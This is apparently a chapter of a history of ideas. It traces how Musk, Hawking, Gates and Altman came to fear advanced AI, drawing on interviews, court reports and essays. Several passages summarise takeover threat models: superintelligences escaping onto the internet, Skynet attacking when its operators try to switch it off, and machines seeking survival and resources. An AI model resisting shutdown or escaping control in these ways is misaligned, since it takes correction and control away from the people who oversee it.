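In November 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in *The Myth Of AI*, likened the idea of AI to a religion. News reports about Musk and Hawking had prompted him to record the conversation for Edge.org, a website for scientists and writers run by the literary agent John Brockman. A reply from Musk appeared underneath, among those from other contributors, and soon disappeared, but somebody had taken a screenshot.

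Musk wrote that general-purpose AI was advancing "incredibly fast", at a pace "close to exponential", and that nobody without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" could know how fast. He expected "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. He thought the leading companies recognised the danger and had taken great steps to ensure safety, but he was not sure they could stop bad superintelligences from "escaping into the Internet". He also wrote that he was normally "super pro technology" and had "never raised this issue until recent months". Some online copies lack that last sentence, but SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* and Langley's *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years* both include it.

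The journalist Chuck Bednar reported that Musk's representatives confirmed he had written the comment. A spokesperson said Musk had emailed it to Brockman and had not intended it for publication, so it is probably his most candid statement that year. It is also the only one in which he gave evidence for his view, citing what he had seen of DeepMind.

Yudkowsky's institute, by then called MIRI, responded to the Edge conversation on 18 November with *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). The response describes the comments by Musk and Hawking as apparently "heavily informed by *Superintelligence*". That fairly describes what Musk said in October, but not his forecast. MIRI denied that AI was progressing exponentially or that human-level AI was likely within about 20 years.

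It cited a survey of the world's most cited AI scientists, whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. Bostrom and many of MIRI's staff expected it later than that, but they wanted people to start work early because they thought the problem would take decades to solve. Musk's outer limit for serious danger was 2024, the earliest of the survey's dates. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because a less capable system could also do serious harm, but Musk was still far more alarmed about timing than the people whose book he had been recommending.

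A reader on LessWrong guessed that Musk had been talking to Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. At the end of 2011, Legg had published a forecast in which the most likely year for human-level AI was 2025 and the average was 2028. His forecast was much closer to Musk's view than Bostrom's was, but there is no record of Legg giving Musk a date.

In 2015 Musk mostly acted on the worry. He gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January and helped to found OpenAI in December. In between, he held a series of dinners about AI safety, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023). In May he met privately with President Obama, explained the risk and suggested regulation. Musk told Isaacson that Obama "got it" but was not going to do anything about it. In October he was still making predictions about AI in a talk to students, recorded as Stanford eCorner's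 *Elon Musk's Vision for the Future* (2015).

### What Hassabis told him in 2012

There are three accounts of when the worry began, and they are hard to fit together.

| Account | Who gave it, and when | When the worry began |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with Demis Hassabis | Isaacson and reporters for *The New York Times*, 2023 | 2012 |
| He had "never raised this issue until recent months" | Musk, in a private email, November 2014 | 2014, unless he meant only in public |
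| He had been concerned since college | Musk's lawyer, in court, April 2026 | The 1990s |

Musk met Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, in 2012. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that they met at a conference organised by Peter Thiel's investment fund, which had invested in both DeepMind and SpaceX. Hassabis then toured Musk's rocket factory, and over lunch in the canteen Musk explained why he wanted to settle Mars. In Isaacson's version, Musk said a colony might preserve human consciousness if the earth suffered a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Metz and colleagues also mention overpopulation.

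Hassabis replied that the plan would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He decided that Hassabis might be right and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

Both versions appeared eleven years after the lunch. They may not be independent, because only two people were in the conversation and every version presumably comes from one of them. But Musk's remarks from 2014 support the story. On CNBC that June, long before either version was published, he said that AI would chase people to Mars, the same unusual warning that Hassabis reportedly gave him. He also said he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI. Of the three accounts, this one has the best evidence.

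If this account is accurate, Musk was already thinking about how humanity might die out when Hassabis persuaded him that AI was another possible cause, so he did not need an effective altruist to convince him that extinction would be a disaster. Hassabis was a neuroscientist and former games designer who was trying to build AI himself, not a spokesman for effective altruism.

Some of what Hassabis told Musk may still have come from Bostrom. Hassabis had been at the Oxford conference where the manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated, so Musk could have heard its argument two years before the book was published.

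Hassabis also needed money. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), says the company had "uncomfortable funding constraints" and that Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest further. A warning that AI might destroy a Mars colony was a good way to interest Musk in an AI company. Hassabis may have meant it sincerely, but it was probably also part of a sales pitch.

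### What a lawyer told the jury in 2026

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and sued it in 2024, arguing that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026), Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Musk had been concerned since college about what could happen when computers became smarter than people. "As AI became more advanced, Elon became more worried," Molo said.

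This account suited Musk's case, because the jury would find it easier to believe that he gave OpenAI about $38 million to make AI safe if he had feared AI for most of his life. He was asking the court to undo OpenAI's conversion and remove Altman from its board. He also had a rival company, xAI, launched in 2023. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, noted that a victory for Musk could derail OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public.

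The suit sought more than $150 billion from OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft. The Next Web's *"They stole a charity." "He didn't get his way."* reported that Musk gave up any claim to the money for himself and promised it to OpenAI's non-profit arm. So he personally stood to gain a weaker competitor and to get his own version of OpenAI's history on the record.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, did not dispute that advanced AI could be dangerous. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Savitt implied in cross-examination that Musk became more concerned whenever someone else was in charge. He also asked whether anyone except Musk had ever claimed that the 2015 meeting with Obama was about AI safety.

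Savitt was serving a client too, but the dates give his claim some support. Late in 2013 Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise the money to stop the sale, and Musk told Hassabis on a video call that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, should not control the future of AI. The sale went through in January 2014. Musk's public warnings began five months later, after he had lost his stake in the company he had been watching. But Isaacson writes that Musk had been raising the danger with Page, almost obsessively, since 2012, when Musk was still a DeepMind investor. Losing DeepMind may therefore explain the timing of his public warnings better than it explains his fear.

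The lawyer's claim is compatible with the 2014 email, in which Musk wrote that he had never raised the issue before, because a person can worry for twenty years without mentioning it. But if Isaacson is right about the talks with Page, Musk had already raised it repeatedly in private, so he must have meant that he had never raised it in public. The claim is harder to reconcile with the 2012 lunch. Someone who had feared intelligent machines since college would hardly have needed a minute's silence to absorb the idea that they might be dangerous, although he might not have considered that they could reach Mars. Students often wonder about clever computers, and Molo may have presented an early interest of that kind as a lifelong fear.

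According to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours in May 2026 and found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Because the verdict was based on a deadline, it is not evidence of how old or how sincere his worry was.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk testified in court that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The word, more often spelled "speciesist", means someone who favours their own species. Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk sometimes stayed at Page's house.

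Musk and Larry Page fell out at Musk's birthday party in California's Napa Valley. Musk argued that without safeguards AI might replace humans or even wipe them out. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence and consciousness, which he saw as just the next stage of evolution. Musk answered that he was "pro-human".

Page held that a conscious machine could be as valuable as a person, and on this point he was closer to Bostrom than Musk was. Bostrom had counted minds running on computers among the lives at stake, but he and Page drew opposite conclusions about whether to hurry.

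Isaacson dates the party to 2013. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, date it to July 2015, when Musk was celebrating his forty-fourth birthday, and Musk also testified that the exchange took place in 2015. The later date is probably right, unless the two men had the same argument twice. If the insult came in 2015, it cannot have caused the 2014 warnings. Even if it came in 2013, Musk was already afraid of AI when the argument started, so the quarrel does not explain where he got the fear, though it helps to explain why he wanted a rival to Google.

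### From Yudkowsky to Musk by way of Thiel

An indirect route led from Yudkowsky's circle to Musk, starting with Shane Legg. According to Time magazine, by 2023 Legg had been preoccupied with human-level AI for more than two decades. He knew the Singularity Institute's work and criticised it in 2009, before he helped start DeepMind. He wrote that the institute seemed to think only one centrally coordinated project, building a provably correct system, could produce safe AI. He compared this to betting everything on one horse, and preferred to fund several promising teams and drop the ones that made no progress.

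In 2010 Legg and Hassabis went to the United States to look for investors. *Book Review*, an essay on Mallaby's history, recounts that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the conference associated with Yudkowsky's institute, and introduced him to Yudkowsky there. Yudkowsky then introduced the founders to Thiel, who had given money to the institute. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his fund invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), which made him DeepMind's first major investor. Two years later Hassabis met Musk at the fund's conference.

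Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to an investor, and without that introduction Hassabis might have met Musk later or not at all. But the introduction does not show that Yudkowsky was the source of Hassabis's later warning to Musk that machines could be dangerous. Hassabis could have got that idea from Yudkowsky, Legg, Bostrom or his own work, and the people involved probably could not say exactly which.

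In 2010, effective altruism had no name and had barely begun. Metz and colleagues describe Yudkowsky as a leader of a community whose members called themselves "Rationalists or, in later years, effective altruists", which could easily give the impression that the movement was behind DeepMind and, through DeepMind, Musk's warnings. The people along this route were a self-taught AI theorist, an investor with libertarian politics and two scientists who wanted to build intelligent machines, and they had met through a conference about the singularity. If Musk's worry did come by this route, he and the effective altruists who took up AI both got it from the same older circle, as the common-source account predicts.

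Thiel is unlikely to have passed on the fear himself, if Karnofsky was right about his enthusiasm for faster innovation. He had also had years to raise the subject with Musk, since their business dealings went back to the payments company PayPal. Yet in both versions of the lunch at SpaceX, Hassabis had to explain the danger.

### Doubts on LessWrong

LessWrong readers discussed the CNBC interview in June 2014, and they did not treat Musk as one of their own. One asked whether his mention of *The Terminator* meant that he had fallen for the usual story in which AI rebels "because it's evil". Another had a rule of thumb that anyone who brought up Skynet, the computer network in the film, was probably not worth listening to. A third thought Musk was saying only that AI might have unexpected dangers, which was too vague to suggest that he reasoned as they did.

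They had a practical reason to care about this. One reader recalled dismissing everyone who feared AI, because all the arguments he had heard involved wicked or power-hungry machines. He changed his mind only after reading about a machine that destroys the world to make paperclips. He thought talk of killer robots drove away intelligent people who could see the reasoning was bad.

Others defended the film because Skynet never gloats or does harm for its own sake. It attacks when its operators try to switch it off. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted similar behavior from a machine with almost any goal. One reader hoped that Musk's interest might lead him to support MIRI. Another imagined a MIRI report "magically" landing on his desk, which suggests that this reader knew of no ordinary way to get one to him.

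One commenter was unimpressed by Musk's investment in DeepMind, complaining that the company was doing standard AI research and no safety engineering, and that good intentions would not make its systems any safer.

The discussion is useful because these people had no reason to play down a connection, and would have been delighted to learn that a famous businessman had got his ideas from their forum. They had spent years refining the argument for AI risk as a community, yet in June they mostly did not recognise it in what Musk said. Ordinary readers would not have known whom he was meeting in private, however, and some might have judged him differently in October, when he was talking about utility functions.

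Some readers were still unsure of Musk five months later, when the Edge comment appeared. One suspected a hoax because "10 years at most" seemed too overconfident for Musk to have written. Another, who had a technical background in AI, objected that sitting in on demonstrations and chatting with chief executives did not make him an expert.

### The recommendation of 2022

In August 2022 Musk recommended MacAskill's new book, *What We Owe the Future*, on Twitter and called it "a close match for my philosophy". People who think his warnings came from effective altruism often quote this remark. It is good evidence that by 2022 he agreed with much of longtermism, or at least liked to say he did.

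Musk's description of MacAskill's book as a "match" for his own views is weak evidence about 2014. He made it eight years later, after he had spoken at effective altruism's main conference and had plenty of time to pick up the movement's ideas. The word "match" also most naturally means that the book agreed with what he already thought. He had been talking about Mars as insurance against the end of civilisation since at least 2012, and a person with that plan would probably enjoy a book about protecting the long-term future, whoever had written it. MacAskill's earlier book, *Doing Good Better*, could not have prompted Musk's first warnings, since it appeared a year after them.

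## Stephen Hawking: a warning first made in 2001

Hawking put his worry about computers in writing in 2001, about eight years before effective altruism began to take shape, so it is easier to date than Musk's. He had said that a new species would one day follow mankind, and that September the German magazine *Focus* asked him whether it was more likely to be robots with superior intelligence or a race of genetically engineered superhumans.

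### What he told *Focus*

British newspapers reported the interview a day before it was published, and garbled it. In *Hawking*, published in *The Independent on Sunday*, Carrell (2001) wrote that the physicist wanted to genetically engineer people so that computers would not overtake them. In *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, published in *The Observer*, Paton Walsh (2001) gave much the same account and quoted him as saying that computers double their performance every month, a rate that would make a computer about 4,000 times as powerful in a year.

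Kurzweil's website, which had repeated the story, then asked Hawking for his original words and published them in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001). Hawking had written that genetic engineering could improve the human race, but only slowly, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a genetic change, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over". He therefore thought people urgently needed to connect computers directly to their brains, so that the machines would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it.

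Angelica blamed the confusion on translation from English into German and back. The newspapers had presented the slower remedy as the main one, but they probably hadn't invented it. Both quoted Hawking as saying that people should take the genetic route if they wanted biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones. That sentence isn't in the passage he gave to Kurzweil's website, but he had said something very similar in a lecture three years earlier, so it may well come from another part of the interview.

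In October the science journalist Roger Highfield raised the subject again for *The Daily Telegraph*. Hawking answered with the same passage, word for word, in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001), so the corrected wording is reliable.

Hawking had expressed parts of the idea earlier. In *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) imagined sending machines to other stars, where they would mine planets and build more machines. They would be a new form of life and could eventually replace life based on DNA. He did not present this as a threat. The dangers to humanity he named in the same lecture were nuclear war, a genetically engineered virus and an unstable greenhouse effect.

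Hawking came closer to a warning in his 1998 White House lecture, *Science in the Next Millennium*. He said that computers were still less complex than an earthworm's brain, but that their speed and complexity doubled every 18 months. He saw no reason why complicated circuits could not be intelligent if complicated molecules could, and he thought intelligent computers could presumably design better ones. He said humans would have to become more complex too for biology to keep ahead. But he expected little of this to happen within a hundred years, and he called himself an optimist.

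By 2001 Hawking thought the matter was urgent. He didn't explain what had changed his mind, and he didn't name anyone as a source for the fear in either interview. His only premises were the growth of computing power and the slowness of evolution, and a physicist could have worked out the danger from those.

### The same words in 2014

On 2 December 2014 Hawking presented a new speech system that Intel had built for him with SwiftKey, a British company whose software learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. A question about the system led to his most famous remark on AI, when he told the BBC in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He also spoke to the *Financial Times*, and much of what he said in *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* came from his earlier work.

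| Subject | Earlier wording | December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of computers | They "double their speed and memories every 18 months" (2001) | They "double their speed and memory capacity every 18 months" |
| The danger | They "will develop intelligence and take over" (2001) | They "develop intelligence and take over" |
| Self-improvement | Engineered superhumans improve themselves "at an ever-increasing rate" (1996) | AI would redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate" |
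| Ordinary humans | They "won't be able to compete" with the superhumans (1996) | They "couldn't compete" with AI |
| Other threats | Nuclear war, an engineered virus, an unstable greenhouse effect (1996) | Nuclear war, engineered viruses, catastrophic global warming |

In 1996 Hawking described genetically improved people who would leave everyone else behind. By 2014 he was using the same phrases to describe machines leaving the whole human race behind.

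Hawking had to assemble each new sentence slowly through a computer, so it made sense to reuse old ones. The repetition also gives better evidence of the origin of his warning than we have for Musk's, because Hawking's own words from 2001 survive, while what we know of Musk's early worry comes from stories that other people told years later.

They don't show where he first came across the idea. Good, Vinge, Moravec and Joy had all published by then, and Hawking could have read any of them or heard about them from a colleague. He also knew plenty of science fiction. He had appeared in *Star Trek* and had mentioned *The Terminator* at the White House.

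Hawking's 2001 warning also doesn't explain why he returned to the subject in 2014. People can hold an opinion for years, seldom mention it, and then take it up again because their friends have. In 2001 he had written only of computers taking over, but in 2014 he went further and spoke of the end of the human race. By then he had spent almost two years on the advisory board of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and had put his name to an article that called for research on the danger.

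### The article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

That article, from the spring of 2014, began at the first meeting of the Future of Life Institute. About thirty students, professors and others from the Boston area met on 15 March at the home of MIT physicist Max Tegmark. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) recalls that they agreed to start by making AI safety research mainstream. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics and Tegmark's colleague at MIT, suggested an opinion article to make the issue harder to ignore.

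Tegmark recruited the other two authors, his fellow physicist Hawking and Stuart Russell, whom he had not yet met. *The New York Times* and many other American newspapers turned the article down, so he posted it on his *Huffington Post* blog, and Arianna Huffington put it at the top of the front page. In Britain, *The Independent* printed it under a headline that began with the name of its most famous author, Hawking.

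Tegmark says that the article went through many edits, but not who wrote the first draft. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström guessed at the time, in *Transcendence trailer* (Haggstrom, 2014), that Tegmark had taken the initiative and done the writing, because the article closely resembled an earlier piece by Tegmark in content and style. He was right, or nearly right, about the initiative, although the suggestion was Wilczek's.

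Some of the article's content looks like Russell's. It mentions that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets. Russell had made the same point weeks earlier, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). The four scientists also called success in creating AI the "biggest event in human history". Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) a November 2013 talk in which he proposed five candidates for the "biggest event in the future of humanity".

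The article mentions none of Hawking's favourite points: the doubling of computer performance every 18 months, the slowness of biological evolution, and the connection of computers to brains. It shows what he was willing to sign, but it is poor evidence of how he reasoned on his own.

The four began with the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, and warned that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They thought self-driving cars, digital assistants such as Siri and the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* would look minor beside the advances of the coming decades. They wrote that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, but might also bring autonomous weapons in the near term and economic upheaval after that.

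Looking further ahead, they argued that no law of physics prevents anyone from arranging matter so that it computes better than a human brain, and that superhuman machines could then set off the intelligence explosion Good had described. Such machines might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and invent weapons that nobody understands. In the short term, they wrote, the effect of AI depends on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

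They then asked readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", yet they thought it was treating AI in much this way. Henshall reports in *Stuart Russell* that Russell later used a version of the joke in which the aliens email and get an out-of-office reply. The original may have been Russell's, though he could equally have borrowed it from the article.

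The comparison shows well why people might prepare for something decades away. But the aliens have announced that they are coming and roughly when, while researchers in 2014 disagreed about whether superintelligence would arrive and when. The article also leaves out the step Bostrom had worked hardest on. The four explained how a machine could become powerful enough to escape control, but not why such a machine would have bad aims or do anything harmful.

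They complained that almost nobody was doing serious research on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes. They named four: Bostrom's institute at Oxford, Yudkowsky's MIRI, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute.

In its notice of the article, the Future of Humanity Institute treated this as a citation of its work, but *The Independent*'s version only lists the institute.

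The authors had closer ties to these institutes than most readers could have known. Tegmark had just co-founded the last of them, and Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, according to a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty (Moss, 2014). *The Independent*'s notes on the authors list their university posts, prizes and books, but not these connections. The appeal for research thus came partly from people with a stake in the institutes that would do it. That does not make the appeal wrong, but the four scientists did not arrive at it independently.

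Tegmark credits the article with starting a wave of press coverage that Musk, Gates and others joined. Musk gave his first public warning within a couple of months, but he had already been worrying in private for about two years.

### How Russell came to the subject

Of the four authors, only Russell was an AI researcher. In the mid-1990s he and Peter Norvig published a textbook that became the standard one in the field. Its first edition ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell says in *Human Compatible* that the section mentioned good and bad outcomes but came to no firm conclusion. He also ran a workshop in the late 1990s called "The Big Picture", which left him with the impression that most of his colleagues were not interested in the long-term effects of their work.

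He recalls that by 2010 many people, most of them outside the field, had begun to think that superhuman AI might be a bad thing. By 2013 he believed it might be the most important question facing humanity. He tried out the idea in public that November at an art gallery in south London, before an audience of mostly retired people.

Staff from GiveWell, an effective altruist organization, sought Russell out for an interview in February 2014, two weeks before the meeting at Tegmark's house. He told them that progress in AI and the billions of dollars at stake had weakened the case for waiting. He said the subject lacked a technical framework and suggested shutting about a dozen researchers away for a week or two to begin one. He was already on the board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he had joined together with Peter Singer. The centre's *Advisory Board additions*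 introduces Singer as a leading figure in effective altruism. Russell therefore had some contact with the movement before he signed the article, although his question predated the movement by about fifteen years.

Russell's answer owed more to Bostrom. He mentioned Bostrom's paperclip argument to GiveWell months before *Superintelligence* came out, and in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he used it to explain what he considered the most convincing reason for worry, which was that a machine might be extremely good at pursuing a goal its makers had specified slightly wrongly. He hoped machines could learn what people want by watching them. A household robot that sees its owner get up, grind some coffee beans and then look happy should work out that people value coffee in the morning.

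He added to this on the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014, on his way to a choir rehearsal. *AI and Uncertainty* reports that he realized a machine should always remain uncertain about what people want, because it would then have to keep learning from them. By then he was developing the argument himself, which few of the other public figures did.

### From improving people to controlling machines

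In 2001 Hawking thought the danger was that computers would become more intelligent than people, and he proposed making people more intelligent too. The 2014 article does not mention improving people and asks for research into avoiding the risks. At the Zeitgeist conference in London in 2015, Hawking predicted that computers would overtake humans within 100 years. When they did, he said, people would have to make sure that the computers had "goals aligned with ours", as *Stephen Hawking on A.I* records.

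This is a different idea of the problem. People can try to keep up with machines if the danger lies in being less intelligent than them, but if it lies in a machine's goals, people might live safely beside a far more intelligent machine that had the right ones. Hawking's lectures of 1996 and 1998 and his answers of 2001 contain nothing about a computer's goals, which Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell had made the centre of the subject.

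Going by the dates, the institutes could have brought about the change. Hawking joined the Cambridge group on or around his 71st birthday in January 2013, according to VICE's *Stephen Hawking Versus the Robot Apocalypse*, soon after Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees had founded it. That was more than a year before the article. But famous people often lend their names to advisory boards and do little else, and there is no record of what he discussed with the others.

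Hawking's later wording shows more clearly that working with Tegmark and Russell had influenced how he spoke. In October 2016 he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a new research centre in Cambridge. Hawking (2016), in *LCFI Launch*, told the audience that everything civilisation had achieved was "a product of human intelligence", a phrase that appears in almost the same sentence in the joint article. He had begun to reuse the article as he had long reused his own lectures.

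The new fear replaced Hawking's old one gradually. In December 2014, months after the article, he did not mention research or goals to the BBC or the *Financial Times*. He recommended space colonies to the *Financial Times* because he thought some disaster on Earth was nearly certain within the next 1,000 or 10,000 years. Colonies would help against a virus or a nuclear war, but Hassabis had already pointed out to Musk that intelligent machines could follow people there.

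Hawking probably got the language of aligned goals from Russell, Tegmark and the institutes around them, but little or none of his fear of AI. Even that language may not have come from effective altruism, since Good and Yudkowsky had both considered the question of a machine's goals before the movement began.

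## Bill Gates, Sam Altman and Steve Wozniak

Gates, Altman and Apple co-founder Wozniak all spoke publicly about the danger of AI within eight weeks in early 2015. Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and Hawking's warning that it could "spell the end of the human race" had by then been in the news for months, so any of the three could have picked up the concern there. They had given the subject very different amounts of thought. Gates answered a stranger's question online, Altman wrote two long essays, and Wozniak raised the subject in an interview that also covered the Apple Watch and electric cars.

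### Gates on Reddit

On 28 January 2015, Gates answered questions from the public on Reddit. One user asked how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic would help by limiting what machines could know. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reports his answer, which did not address encryption. Gates said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which should be good for people if they managed it well. "A few decades after that", he thought, they would be intelligent enough to worry about. He agreed with Musk "and some others", and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

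Gates did not explain how such a machine would do harm. He wrote nothing about its goals or about an intelligence explosion, and the word "existential" came from the user. He may therefore have feared extinction, or only that people would lose control of important decisions.

Design News (2015) quotes Gates's forecast that within ten years computers would be very good at vision, translation and understanding speech, and robots would be able to pick fruit or move a hospital patient. If the danger came a few decades after that, it would arrive around the middle of the century or later. Musk had privately predicted serious danger within ten years at most. Gates shared Musk's concern, but his timeline was closer to that of Bostrom and MIRI.

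Microsoft was not an obvious source of Gates's worry. The Week's *Bill Gates* points out that only days before he expressed it, Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft Research, had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks. Gates had an older connection to the subject through Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) carried Gates's praise for his skill at predicting the future of AI. Kurzweil was an optimist, so this connection better explains why Gates expected superintelligence than why he feared it.

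Two months after the Reddit session, Gates discussed AI with Musk in public, reportedly at the Boao Forum, a conference in China, with Robin Li of the search company Baidu as host. Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, quoted Gates's question about people who dismissed the problem: "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also reported that Gates called the institute's new research programme, which Musk was paying for, "absolutely fantastic".

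Gates reportedly recommended *Superintelligence* in the same conversation. If so, he and Musk were relying on the same book by March, but Gates may not have read it before he wrote his answer in January. *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reported that in another Reddit session a year later, Gates again agreed with Musk, and this time also with Hawking.

### Close to the movement on poverty

The day before he answered the question about superintelligence, Gates attended a donor conference in Berlin held by Gavi, a partnership that brings vaccines to poor countries. A photograph in TheBlaze's *Billionaire Elon Musk Warned That Humanity ‘Should Be Concerned’ About This* (2015) shows him there. The Fiscal Times (2015) reported that users on Reddit kept asking about his charity work, especially a machine that turned sewage into clean drinking water. Vaccines and sanitation were typical of what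 his foundation paid for.

Much of this was close to what GiveWell wanted from a charity, and Peter Singer had long praised Gates as a model giver. Gates had not needed the movement to start giving, since his foundation dates from 2000. Even so, if admiration and a shared interest in global health were enough to spread the argument about extinction, he should have been among the first to adopt it.

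There is little sign that Gates accepted that argument. Doing so would have required him to move a good deal of money away from vaccines, or explain why not, and he went on giving mainly to health and development. Altman hoped to interest him in the organisation that became OpenAI. In June 2015 Altman suggested Gates as one of five people to govern it, and that October he was still hoping for a donation, according to Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Gates was not among the backers OpenAI announced in December.

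Gates may have thought that Musk was already handling the problem, or that nobody yet knew how to spend the money well. But Gates's giving, which Singer admired for saving the lives of people who already existed, is poor evidence that he accepted the astronomical-stakes argument.

### Altman's case for fear

Altman had been interested in AI since he was a student at Stanford, where he worked in the university's AI laboratory. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), which opened Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes a 2014 blog post by Altman about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. Altman thought AGI would be "the biggest development in technology ever" and complained that the good companies working on it were very secretive. In the passages Musk quotes, Altman sounds excited and curious, but not yet afraid.

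In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, posted on 25 February 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence, his name for superintelligence, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed and then kills most of those it infects. But he thought a virus would probably leave survivors, and that most people already feared such threats.

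Altman's explanation of how a machine might kill everyone is much fuller than anything Gates or Hawking offered in public:

1. Most machine intelligence tries to optimise a "fitness function", a score that measures how well a program is doing.
2. Programs often raise their score in ways nobody predicted. Altman had learned this in the Stanford laboratory.
3. Somebody will probably give a program the aim "survive and reproduce". Even if nobody does, surviving is a useful step towards many other aims.
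4. Most aims, if one thinks about them for long enough, could make use of resources that people are using.
5. A machine could therefore wipe people out while pursuing some other aim, without caring about them either way.

He compared the last step to washing our hands. We have nothing against the bacteria, but we don't want them to interfere with our plans.

This is Bostrom's argument about convergence put in biological terms, and Altman openly acknowledged the influence, calling *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic". The evolutionary language was more his own. If humans were no longer the fittest species, he wrote, they might disappear, and in a sense that would be "the system working as designed". Larry Page had concluded that people need not mind. Altman answered that as a human "programmed to survive and reproduce", he felt people should fight it.

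Altman was less careful about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no trace of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. One of his four favourite explanations was that biological life always builds machine intelligence, which then destroys its makers and "for some reason" makes itself undetectable. It is hard to think of such a reason, because a machine that takes resources from its makers would presumably go on to take them from other planets and stars, and would then probably be easier for astronomers to notice than a civilisation like ours.

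### How soon, and what governments should do

Altman refused to give a date. He argued that software and computing power were both improving exponentially, and that programs able to improve themselves would add to this exponential growth. Progress might therefore look slow and then suddenly "go vertical". But he conceded that forty years of research had achieved little on learning and creativity, which seemed to be the hard parts. He thought human intelligence might come from a few simple algorithms running on a great deal of computing power, so researchers could be one algorithm away, but they could also be completely off track.

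Many people agreed that superhuman machine intelligence would be dangerous but were sure that it would never arrive or was very far off. Altman called this certainty "sloppy, dangerous thinking", though he thought the technology was probably decades away.

For readers who wanted to make their own guess, Altman suggested starting with the brain. It has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, and he assumed that an average cell fires five times a second:

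100 trillion connections × 5 signals per second = 500 trillion signals per second

The fastest supercomputers of 2015 could already perform more operations than that each second. If one operation per signal is enough, which nobody knows, only the algorithms were missing. Altman had been surprised by how well neural networks could describe complicated photographs, and by programs that beat people at video games they had never seen before. He thought AI was still weak at learning without labelled examples or rewards.

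A few days later Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, called on the American government, and every other government, to regulate the technology. He made five proposals:

- Governments should look for groups that are training a powerful machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies should regularly show regulators what their systems can do, but not how they work.
- Beyond a certain point, developers should work only on computers with no connection to a network, let outsiders review parts of their code, and have a person approve every round of self-improvement.
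- The first superhuman machine should follow built-in rules. It must not harm humanity directly or indirectly, it should detect rival machines but do nothing about them, and it should otherwise have no effect on the world.
- Groups that comply should get plenty of research money, especially for work on safety.
- Somebody should plan how people and such machines could live together in the long run. The most optimistic version, Altman thought, was some kind of merger between the two.

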